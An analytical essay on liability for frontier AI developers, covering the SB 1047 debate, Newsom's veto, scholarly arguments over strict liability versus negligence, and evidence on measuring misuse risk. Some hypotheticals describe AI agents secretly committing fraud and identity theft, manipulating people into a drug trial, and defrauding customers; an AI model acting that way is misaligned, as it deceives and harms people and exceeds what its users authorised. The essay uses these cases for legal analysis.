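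The guidance already existed in draft. NIST had released the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) on 26 July and invited comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The institute was the part of NIST that worked on frontier models. The draft recommended that a developer list the ways malicious people might use a model and estimate how much the model would help them compared with other tools they had. The developer should then decide what level of risk it would not accept, protect the weights, and hold the model back until it had managed the risk.

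On measurement, however, the draft supported Lofgren. It described methods for evaluating safeguards as "nascent" and acknowledged that it was often unclear how a measured capability related to real harm. Testers may also have less time than attackers, and some realistic tests would be too dangerous to run. The draft set no pass mark and left each organisation to choose its own threshold. SIIA, a software industry association, asked NIST to label some of the practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the second draft, released in January 2025, which added an appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk.

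Lofgren's most important claim, that the bill based its liability provisions on this missing guidance, was wrong. Liability depended on breaking the bill's own duties, and the list of factors for judging reasonable care did not mention NIST. She could have made a better objection to the bill's dates. Penalties and annual audits would have begun in January 2026, while the state had until January 2027 to issue safety guidance and binding rules for auditors. Auditors might have had to spend up to a year checking compliance with a duty of reasonable care before the state had told them how to conduct an audit. Delaying only the audits until the rules were ready would have solved this.

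Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied on 11 August that the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would do what the bill required. This was partly true. Anthropic's July letter confirms that 16 companies, including Anthropic, had committed in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But a promise to run tests does not show that good tests exist. The companies had promised to do their best with the methods they had, and Wiener wanted to make such promises enforceable.

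He also described the bill as milder than it was at the time. He wrote that it required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. The June version also required "reasonable assurance", a much stricter standard. Amendments made four days after his letter brought the bill closer to his description.

The two also disagreed about the emergency shutdown requirement. Lofgren feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time. Wiener replied that the requirement did not apply once a model had left the developer's possession, for example after open release. The final text clearly supports his reading, but the committee's June summary was less clear because its definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" without adding that the developer had to control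 it. Lofgren's concern was still reasonable for businesses that rent access to a model, because the developer controls those models.

Wiener's broadest reply was that if legislators insisted on waiting until standards were completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all". Lofgren had asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, not to wait for complete clarity, but she did not specify what study would be enough, who should do it, or by when. Congress did eventually write standards for steamboats and cars, so "never" was an exaggeration, but the pause on passenger spaceflight rules shows how long an open-ended delay can last.

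The amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight members of Congress from California, including her, had written to Newsom on 15 August that it was difficult or impossible "to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), another Democrat among the eight, welcomed the extra flexibility but repeated that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". They proposed instead that the federal government control the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls would be useful whatever anyone learns about AI models, but they would do little about cyberattacks and would not settle who pays if a model helps someone get past the controls.

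### Anthropic's letters: the same premise, a different conclusion

Anthropic agreed with Lofgren that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent catastrophes, but in its letter of 23 July it proposed keeping liability for companies whose defective safety plans contributed to one. Under this proposal, before any harm occurred, the state could punish a company for failing to publish or carry out its plan or for lying about it, and could act against an imminent catastrophic risk, but it could not tell the company what the plan should contain.

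Anthropic compared an AI model to a laptop to explain why developers should share responsibility for misuse. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer shouldn't have to pay, because it has no realistic way to prevent this, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. This reasoning also answers Castro's objection about foresight, since a developer can know that some people will ask about nerve agents without foreseeing every use.

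Anthropic also argued in the letter that uncertainty is a stronger reason to avoid detailed rules than to avoid liability. If companies must pay for catastrophes, each has a reason to look for a safety test that works, and can draw on knowledge that a government agency lacks. Anthropic called safety plans "wet clay" that could harden too early. It added that companies that did not believe in catastrophic risk could decline to prepare for it, "at their own peril".

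This proposal has a gap. A developer would share liability only if its plan fell short of "best practices or relevant standards", so a court would still need to know what the best practices were. Anthropic expected them to emerge as companies experimented. If a catastrophe came first, the court would instead have to compare companies with one another and ask what each had known. Strict liability, which some legal scholars were proposing, would avoid the question. The proposal also depended on the company being able to pay.

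A developer that decided not to prepare would have endangered itself and could also have caused the deaths of people who had never dealt with it. Anthropic did ask for a power to act against imminent catastrophic risks. It also had a commercial interest in these changes. It already had a safety plan of the kind it wanted the law to require, so the law would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival without one.

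After the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Amodei had left liability out of his Senate testimony, but the letter, which he signed, listed stronger liability for catastrophes among the ways to make safety plans effective.

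In the August letter, Anthropic argued that because best practices were still a matter for research, there was reason both to avoid writing detailed rules too early and to push companies to spend money on the research. If courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a disaster, the company had an incentive to improve the plan beforehand. This directly answers those who want measurement to come first, because liability may help get companies to do the measuring. The letter offered no evidence that liability would have this effect, and a company might respond by improving its paperwork more than its tests.

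Anthropic still had concerns about how the bill would be enforced before any harm occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with every part of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under binding rules that the Government Operations Agency had yet to write. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions to enforce any part of the bill before anyone was hurt, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Calvin answered such worries by saying that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That limit would have excluded trivial breaches, but a judge would still have had to assess the threat. Anthropic also objected that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting an incident. In July it had asked for 15 days, so that engineers could deal with the problem before writing about it.

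Anthropic thought that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three. On those estimates, serious misuse could become possible a year before detailed rules made sense. A liability law could cover that year, which is a better argument for acting early than claiming that the science was already mature.

### What the industry coalition objected to

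Before the final vote, the main business coalition, led by the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), sent legislators a sheet of objections called *Floor Alert*. *Floor Alert* compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody could ever misuse an engine to build a dangerous car, then holding them "automatically liable" for any harm. This did not describe the amended bill, which required developers to take reasonable care but not to guarantee against misuse. A harm counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it.

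The coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance that a third party would do something terrible with it. Under negligence law it can be, because reasonable care does not require eliminating every risk. The claim that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns was misleading. Such a campaign could technically have qualified, but only if it did something like $500 million of damage.

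A better objection concerned open models that other people alter. CalChamber gave the example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. If the third party spent enough, it would become the developer of a new model. Below that spending level, the bill's drafting was confused. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap alterations that most worried the coalition, though the drafters probably meant to include them. Either way, the original developer had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, and nobody had a reliable method of anticipating everything that others might do to a published model.

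The opponents disagreed about whether guidance existed. CalChamber cited the NIST draft as proof that the federal government was acting, so California did not need to. Twelve days after the draft appeared, Lofgren had said that NIST's guidance did not exist. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and also complained that they would duplicate federal efforts. Those efforts were largely voluntary guidance, and a legal duty to take care does not duplicate advice on how to do so.

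Many of the other objections had nothing to do with timing. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's basic fault was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse", while OpenAI (2024) emphasised its support for federal regulation. Both objections would still apply to a state law like SB 1047 even if NIST had published perfect evaluations.

### Newsom's veto

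Newsom's main reason for the veto was that the bill selected models by size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The first criticism was accurate, because officials could change the computing threshold but could not extend the bill to a new model that cost less than $100 million to train. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

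In his message, Newsom relied only partly on the lack of standards. He described AI as "a technology still in its infancy", said that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and noted that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance. This resembles Lofgren's argument, but Newsom did not write that liability should wait for that guidance, and he did not discuss the bill's penalties. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable.

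His preferred approach would have needed better measurement than the bill did. He asked whether the law should select models by cost and computing power or by their actual risks. Computing operations and their cost are easy to calculate. To select models by their actual risks, officials would first have to measure those risks, and Lofgren and the U.S. AI Safety Institute both described that kind of measurement as immature. A size threshold is a crude substitute, but a legislature can use it while the measurements improve.

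Lofgren praised the veto the same day. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the federal government should handle the matter. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

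## The reply that liability does not need standards, 2024 to 2025

Some legal scholars objected that SB 1047 relied too much on standards. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, complained that the May 2024 version made developers liable only for omitting precautions that the bill listed. He argued that nobody knew how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a company could take every listed precaution and still cause a disaster. Unlike Lofgren, who treated the immaturity of the science as a reason to wait, Weil treated it as a reason to make developers pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they have been.

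Ramakrishnan (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article) and Choi (*Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024) also think courts can act before standards exist, but both prefer negligence to strict liability.

### Strict liability without agreement about the risk

In June 2025, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that relying heavily on tort law "might be premature", because norms around AI were still forming and people did not fully understand the technology. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that disagreement about the technology is a reason to prefer liability to other kinds of rule. Officials who write a safety rule or approve a product have to decide in advance roughly how dangerous it is, while a court that applies strict liability assesses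 the harm after someone has been hurt. Anyone who believes frontier models are nearly harmless should also expect strict liability to cost developers very little.

Strict liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its model best. The developer can change the design, test for longer, pay for more research or keep the model in-house for a few more months, and no official has to decide which is right.

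Weil thinks courts examine too few of a defendant's decisions in negligence cases. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used well-known safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built a model with those abilities yet.

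Choi points out that strict liability can draw out a company's knowledge of how to prevent harm only if the company has that knowledge. If developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes them for releasing models. Weil accepts that result in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He thinks the responsible course may sometimes be to hold a model back until better safeguards exist.

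A court could impose strict liability without a new statute only by classifying frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, sets two conditions: the activity must pose a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon. Weil finds it hard to deny that a model meets the first condition if it could do $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. He thinks training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations plainly meets the second. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will agree, because they have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and because models with dangerous abilities may soon be common.

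A legislature could avoid that dispute. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which a model does wrong on its own initiative. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

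A court could apply this rule today because the rule takes its standard from human conduct. But it excludes cases in which the user intended the harm, so it would not help most victims of misuse. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) objects to any special rule of this kind because he thinks it would deter people from using AI and favour rich companies over start-ups. He would rely on the general principles that govern harmful conduct. His argument is against new statutes and leaves ordinary negligence claims in place.

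### A precaution that costs $20 million

A numerical example can show what better measurement would and would not change. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on extra safeguards against a kind of misuse that would cause $10 billion in damage. Experts' estimates of how much the safeguards would lower the chance of this disaster range from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. The expected benefit is therefore between $1 million (0.0001 × $10 billion) and $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion).

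Under the Hand formula, the developer should have bought the safeguards if they lower the chance of harm by more than $20 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.2 percentage points. A negligence verdict would depend on which expert the jury believed, as supporters of waiting fear. But better tests could settle the matter without being precise. If they narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 1 percentage point, every estimate would be above 0.2, so the experts would agree that the developer should have bought the safeguards even though their estimates still differed by a factor of three.

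Under strict liability, the developer makes this comparison itself before the release. If it could pay the whole $10 billion, it would gain by buying the safeguards whenever it expected them to lower the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, a $10 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $2 billion one, so its break-even reduction would rise to 1 percentage point ($20 million ÷ $2 billion).

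| Fall in the chance of the disaster | Expected loss avoided | Part the company would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.2 points | $20 million | $4 million |
| 0.5 points | $50 million | $10 million |
| 1 point | $100 million | $20 million |

Between 0.2 and 1 point, the safeguards are worth more than they cost, but a company that considers only its own money will not buy them, even if everyone agrees on the estimate. Waiting for better evaluations would not help, because the obstacle is the company's limited wealth.

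Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover for more hazardous models. In the example, $8 billion of cover on top of the company's own $2 billion would bring its break-even back to 0.2 points, provided the insurer cut the premium by as much as the safeguards cut the risk. An insurer that couldn't tell whether the safeguards worked would charge the same premium with or without them, so the company would have no more reason to buy them than before, though victims would be better off. The insurer might still refuse to cover a reckless company, and Weil values that as a second, more cautious opinion.

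Weil also proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The injuries are small enough for a court to compensate, but the system's deceit suggests that it might have done something catastrophic elsewhere. Weil would have the court add damages for that larger risk.

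How well this works depends on how often such near misses happen. The bankrupt company in the example leaves $8 billion unpaid. If there were ten near misses for each disaster, courts could recover that sum by adding $800 million in punitive damages for each near miss. With only four, the punitive damages for each would have to be $2 billion, which is everything the company has, leaving nothing for the people hurt in the near miss. Weil similarly argues that punitive damages can deal with harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 warnings come before each catastrophe, but probably won't deter the most extreme risks if only ten do.

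Punitive damages of this kind require the sort of estimate that strict liability was supposed to avoid. A court would have to decide how close a small accident had come to a catastrophe, with less evidence than a negligence court would have about a particular safeguard. Weil acknowledges that both insurers and courts would need better evaluation methods. A legislature could therefore impose strict liability for actual harm now and postpone damages for hypothetical catastrophes until somebody can estimate them with more confidence.

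### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks that the risk of bankruptcy counts against strict liability. He imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release makes it more likely to convince a jury that it was careful, and so to survive. Its lawyers can therefore make a case for caution that its managers will listen to.

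Suppose the $20 million safeguards would lower the chance of the disaster from 1.5 to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the company's expected payment would fall from $30 million to $20 million, so it would be spending $20 million to save $10 million. Under negligence, if the company would be liable without the safeguards but not with them, buying them would cut its expected payment from $30 million to nothing, so it would buy them.

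This advantage depends on courts noticing the lapse. If the company expects a jury to blame it only half the time, buying the safeguards saves it an expected $15 million, which is less than they cost. The chance of blame would have to be at least two in three for the savings to cover the cost. Negligence law therefore handles the problem of bankruptcy best when plaintiffs can prove that a safeguard was worth having, and credible standards would make that easier. Without such evidence, neither rule gives the company enough reason to spend the money.

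His other main objection is that much of the good a frontier model does goes to people who never pay the developer for it. Weil argues that a model that does more good than harm should be profitable even under strict liability. But suppose that answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $30 million, is worth another $200 million to the public, and leads to $50 million of harm. Society gains $180 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $20 million and might train its model to refuse such questions.

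Weil responds by proposing public subsidies for useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer would keep a general grant and still avoid the questions that led to lawsuits. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which officials are unlikely to manage. Under a negligence rule, the developer could answer the questions and owe nothing if doing so was reasonable.

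The objection holds against a rule that covers every harm. If a model teaches someone to program and he later uses that skill to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency account, few people would expect the developer to pay. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only help with, say, making a new pathogen, because few people have a lawful use for such help. The boundary is harder to draw in computer security. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model's ability to find flaws in complicated code, which attackers and defenders both need.

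### Proving fault without a written standard

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law so that an injured person did not always have to identify the developer's mistake. If a model encouraged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer was careless. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it had taken care, as steamboat owners had to after 1838.

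The proposal covers only clear malfunctions, and Ramakrishnan offers several ways to define them. A court could ask whether the model's act would have been a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person had done it, or whether the act broke the public's clear expectations of safety. It could also ask whether the model acted against its developer's intentions. This last definition would cover some misuse, such as a model writing malware at a thief's request when its developer didn't want it to. It might also discourage developers from writing down what their models should refuse.

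Negligence law has another gap that better standards would not fill, because it mostly protects people from bodily injury and property damage. If a carelessly built AI sales agent tricks a customer out of her savings, she may have no negligence claim for the money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty of care to cover harm that closely resembles fraud or another recognised wrong.

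Choi suggests borrowing the standard of customary care from medicine. Courts usually judge a doctor by the established practice of the profession, because doctors disagree about what is best. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school is not liable, even if most colleagues would have chosen another treatment. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI, where methods are changing and experts disagree. Developers would have to testify about what their industry does, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

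Under a customary care standard, the jury in the $20 million example would ask how many similar companies had bought the safeguards. It would not need to know whether the safeguards lowered the risk by 0.01 points or 1 point. This answers the objection about measurement, but it gives defendants a great deal of power over the standard. Medicine has many thousands of practitioners, most with no stake in a given lawsuit, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models. If each could pay only $2 billion in damages, none might buy the safeguards, and not buying them would become the custom that excused them all. In the tugboat case, Learned Hand refused to let a trade set its own standard.

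Kierans and colleagues expect voluntary standards to help plaintiffs, but Choi shows that the existing documents settle little. NIST's AI risk framework lists principles such as safety and fairness, leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts disagree about how to measure these qualities. A plaintiff could use it to show that a company had never assessed a risk, but it wouldn't be enough for a jury to decide whether the company should have spent $20 million.

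Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, want legislators to hold back because good policy comes from experience. Lawsuits can supply some of that experience. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private plaintiffs' investigations helped bring about car recalls. Negligence claims are especially useful because the plaintiff has to find out what the company knew and how it made its decisions. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win without that information, although the prospect of punitive damages still gives lawyers a reason to look for it.

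### Hindsight, causation and surprise

Jurors in a negligence case already know that the disaster happened. If expert estimates of a safeguard's benefit range from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, that knowledge will tend to pull jurors towards the higher figure. The danger is greater if, as Frazier worries, judges lack technical training. But a judge can dismiss a weak claim before it reaches a jury, and a customary-care rule would direct attention to what other companies were doing at the time. Strict liability removes the question of blame, but hindsight could still inflate punitive damages.

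Lack of expertise can also favour developers. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists in testing frontier models used to work for the models' developers, may still own shares in those companies, and depend on their cooperation for access. An injured person may have trouble finding a qualified expert willing to testify.

Proving causation may be even harder. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the careless act itself caused the harm. If a developer skipped a month of testing, the plaintiff must show that the tests would have found the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or withheld it. Nobody can trace this causal link through billions of weights, and Weil cites the difficulty as a reason for strict liability.

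Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rules of proof when those rules would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to print a warning, for instance, many courts presume that the customer would have obeyed it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an overdose of a prescription drug, a federal appeals court reasoned that when an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't search for a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court awarded full damages.

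These decisions weaken the causation objection to negligence. But judges are most lenient about proof of causation when the carelessness is plain, as it was in *Gardner*, and they would probably demand stronger proof against a developer that omitted a disputed safeguard.

Strict liability doesn't remove the problem either, because the victim still has to show that the defendant's model contributed to the harm. If the developer has published the weights, a criminal can use a private copy and leave no record with the developer. A developer that wanted to avoid paying damages would therefore have a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier kind of release. The same incentive exists under negligence, but a court can then treat the decision to publish as careless in itself.

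The scholars also disagree about harm that nobody could have predicted. Weil argues that negligence law has "no purchase" when a model behaves in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all may be the careless act. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour. The companies argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

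Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the law. But a jury judging the whole decision to release a model would face a harder task than one judging a single safeguard, because it would have to weigh all the model's risks against all its benefits. Poor evaluations would hamper a negligence court more in judging that decision than Ramakrishnan allows. Strict liability would not cover everything either, since Weil would limit it to foreseeable harm that arises from what makes the activity dangerous. Choi explains that the developer need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how the injury would happen.

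### When a user or thief commits the crime

A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. Courts ask whether the crime was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Under the Second Restatement, the crime does not break the chain if the risk of such a crime was what made the act careless. A developer that omitted safeguards against requests for malware would struggle to argue that such requests were unforeseeable.

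Developers may still argue that malicious prompts are unforeseeable, but Choi notes that courts have sometimes rejected similar arguments about hijackers. He thinks developers will have a better case when someone retrains a model until it behaves quite differently. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient comes to harm, the university may have to pay, but the original developer should not, unless it had reason to doubt the university's competence.

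With ordinary goods, courts often stop such claims earlier by ruling that the seller owed the victim no duty. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers hold a valid licence. In 1985 Oregon's highest court ruled that a gun maker was not strictly liable, because the danger came from misuse of the gun, not from the sale. In 2005 Congress went further and protected gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

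Weil thinks guns are a poor comparison because nobody can make one that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. His distinction holds for requests that hardly any honest user would make, but it is less helpful when honest users and criminals want the same answer, as they often do when asking a model to look for flaws in a program.

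Theft is different because the owner never chose to give the thief anything. Courts have disagreed even about whether the owner of a stolen car is liable for injuries the thief causes. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver broke a traffic rule by leaving a truck unlocked in a Washington alley with the key in the ignition, and whoever took it ran someone over. The court held the owner liable. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's highest court decided that a woman who had left her key in her car owed no duty to the man the thief injured.

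Owners of more dangerous property have sometimes escaped liability too. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), a thief stole a company's dynamite and used it about three weeks later to blow up a family's home in another state. Indiana's highest court thought the bombing too remote from the company's poor storage to hold the company liable. In 2013 North Carolina's highest court ruled that merely owning a lawful but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when another person takes it and commits a crime.

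The most useful precedent for stolen model weights is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax attacks of 2001. Robert Stevens died in the attacks, and his family sued the US government, claiming that the anthrax had come from an army laboratory. Florida's highest court recognised that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard against theft and criminal use, because the harm a thief could do is severe and easy to foresee.

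Weights are more like the anthrax if the developer's own tests have shown that the model gives serious help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Someone who steals such a model probably wants it for those abilities, whereas a car thief seldom means to run people over. A company that steals weights to avoid paying for training is more like the car thief. If harm followed much later, the developer could also use the argument that succeeded in the dynamite case, but it should be weaker for weights because a thief can copy them anywhere within minutes and keep them for years.

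A court can judge much of a company's security without evaluating its model. But it would need evaluations to decide how strong that security should have been, because a harmless model needs far less protection than a dangerous one. The developer's internal test results might be enough for that, even if no recognised body had approved the tests.

Negligence is likely to matter more than product liability in these cases. Product liability covers harm from goods that a business sells or distributes, and a company that loses its model weights to a thief has done neither. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when a company sends its weights to the government for testing and a spy intercepts them, or when it gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff. Harm from a model while the company is using it internally would also fall outside product liability. In each case, an injured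 person could still claim that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

### Losses that no payment can repair

Weil accepts that liability has limits. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. He therefore criticises Anthropic's plan to hold companies responsible after an actual catastrophe, since a company has no reason to fear a lawsuit that nobody could bring or enforce. His proposal addresses these risks only if smaller accidents give plenty of warning. If such accidents turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as for drugs.

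The prospect of bankruptcy might even make a developer more reckless. A company that knows it has caused an enormous loss may have years before a court orders it to pay. Ramakrishnan fears it would spend those years taking larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If it failed, its owners would lose little more than they would have lost anyway.

To counter this, he suggests that legislatures could make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to look for the risk. Legislatures could also impose extra damages on a developer that left out a safeguard a comparable company was using, if that safeguard might have prevented the catastrophe. This second rule would use a competitor's practice in place of a written standard, so courts could apply it as soon as one developer was more careful than another. It would also give every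 developer a reason to want its competitors to stay careless.

An article in *Lawfare* concludes that if the country had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, it should probably choose regulation, with tort law filling the gap until regulation exists. Ramakrishnan has moved toward a similar view. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that "instituting command-and-control regulation may be premature", and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought dangerous capabilities were emerging, although the science of safety was still immature. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is harmed, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check their work.

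## How well misuse and theft risk can be measured, 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, testers could measure what a frontier model can do far better than they could estimate the harm it would cause. Two OpenAI models took over a well-defended practice network in every run they completed, but nobody could say how many real break-ins would follow. The argument for waiting assumes that the measurement of misuse and theft risk is immature, which is still true of some kinds of measurement but no longer true of others.

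Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice network and seeing whether it can break in. To estimate the harm, they would also need to know how many criminals would use the model, what those criminals could do without it, and how strong their targets' defences are. Somebody then has to judge whether the developer's safeguards would stop enough of the criminals. Finally, a recognised body has to write the procedure down so that another laboratory can repeat it.

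Capability tests are the most developed, especially for hacking, while estimates of harm are still mostly guesswork. Safeguard tests can show that one company's safeguards are stronger than another's, but not that they are strong enough. Most written standards are drafts.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

Most tests of biological skill take place on a computer, so they can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the work at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly gave 77 of them AI models and internet access, and the other 76 internet access alone. They had eight weeks, without a teacher, to attempt tasks that imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence,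 using a virus not known to cause disease. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result does not show that the models were useless. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent to finish without AI and 27 per cent with it.

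Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Under their statistical model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. The group with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

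What could a court infer from this? Take the earlier example of safeguards that cost $20 million and a disaster that would cost $10 billion. Suppose 100 people try to build a dangerous virus while the model is in use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that one of them succeeds is then about 1 per cent. If the safeguards would remove all of the model's help, their value depends on how much help that is:

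| How much AI multiplies the chance of success | Chance of the disaster | Expected damage the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 0.74% | −$26 million |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 1.42% | $42 million |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 2.62% | $162 million |

On the central estimate, the developer should have bought the safeguards, but if the true multiple is below 1.2, it did not need to. If only 10 people try, every figure in the last column falls to a tenth, and even the top of the interval, $16 million, no longer justifies the spending. The number of would-be attackers, which no laboratory trial can measure, therefore matters as much as the result of the trial.

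The calculation also applies a figure for one laboratory task to a whole attack. The trial does not support this, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that beginners gained little from the models of mid-2025, but not to defend a much better model released a year later.

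A reanalysis shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. For SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA task, only 29 people with AI had a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent. The original scoring implied a rate of 21 per cent, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Much of the bad advice had come from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

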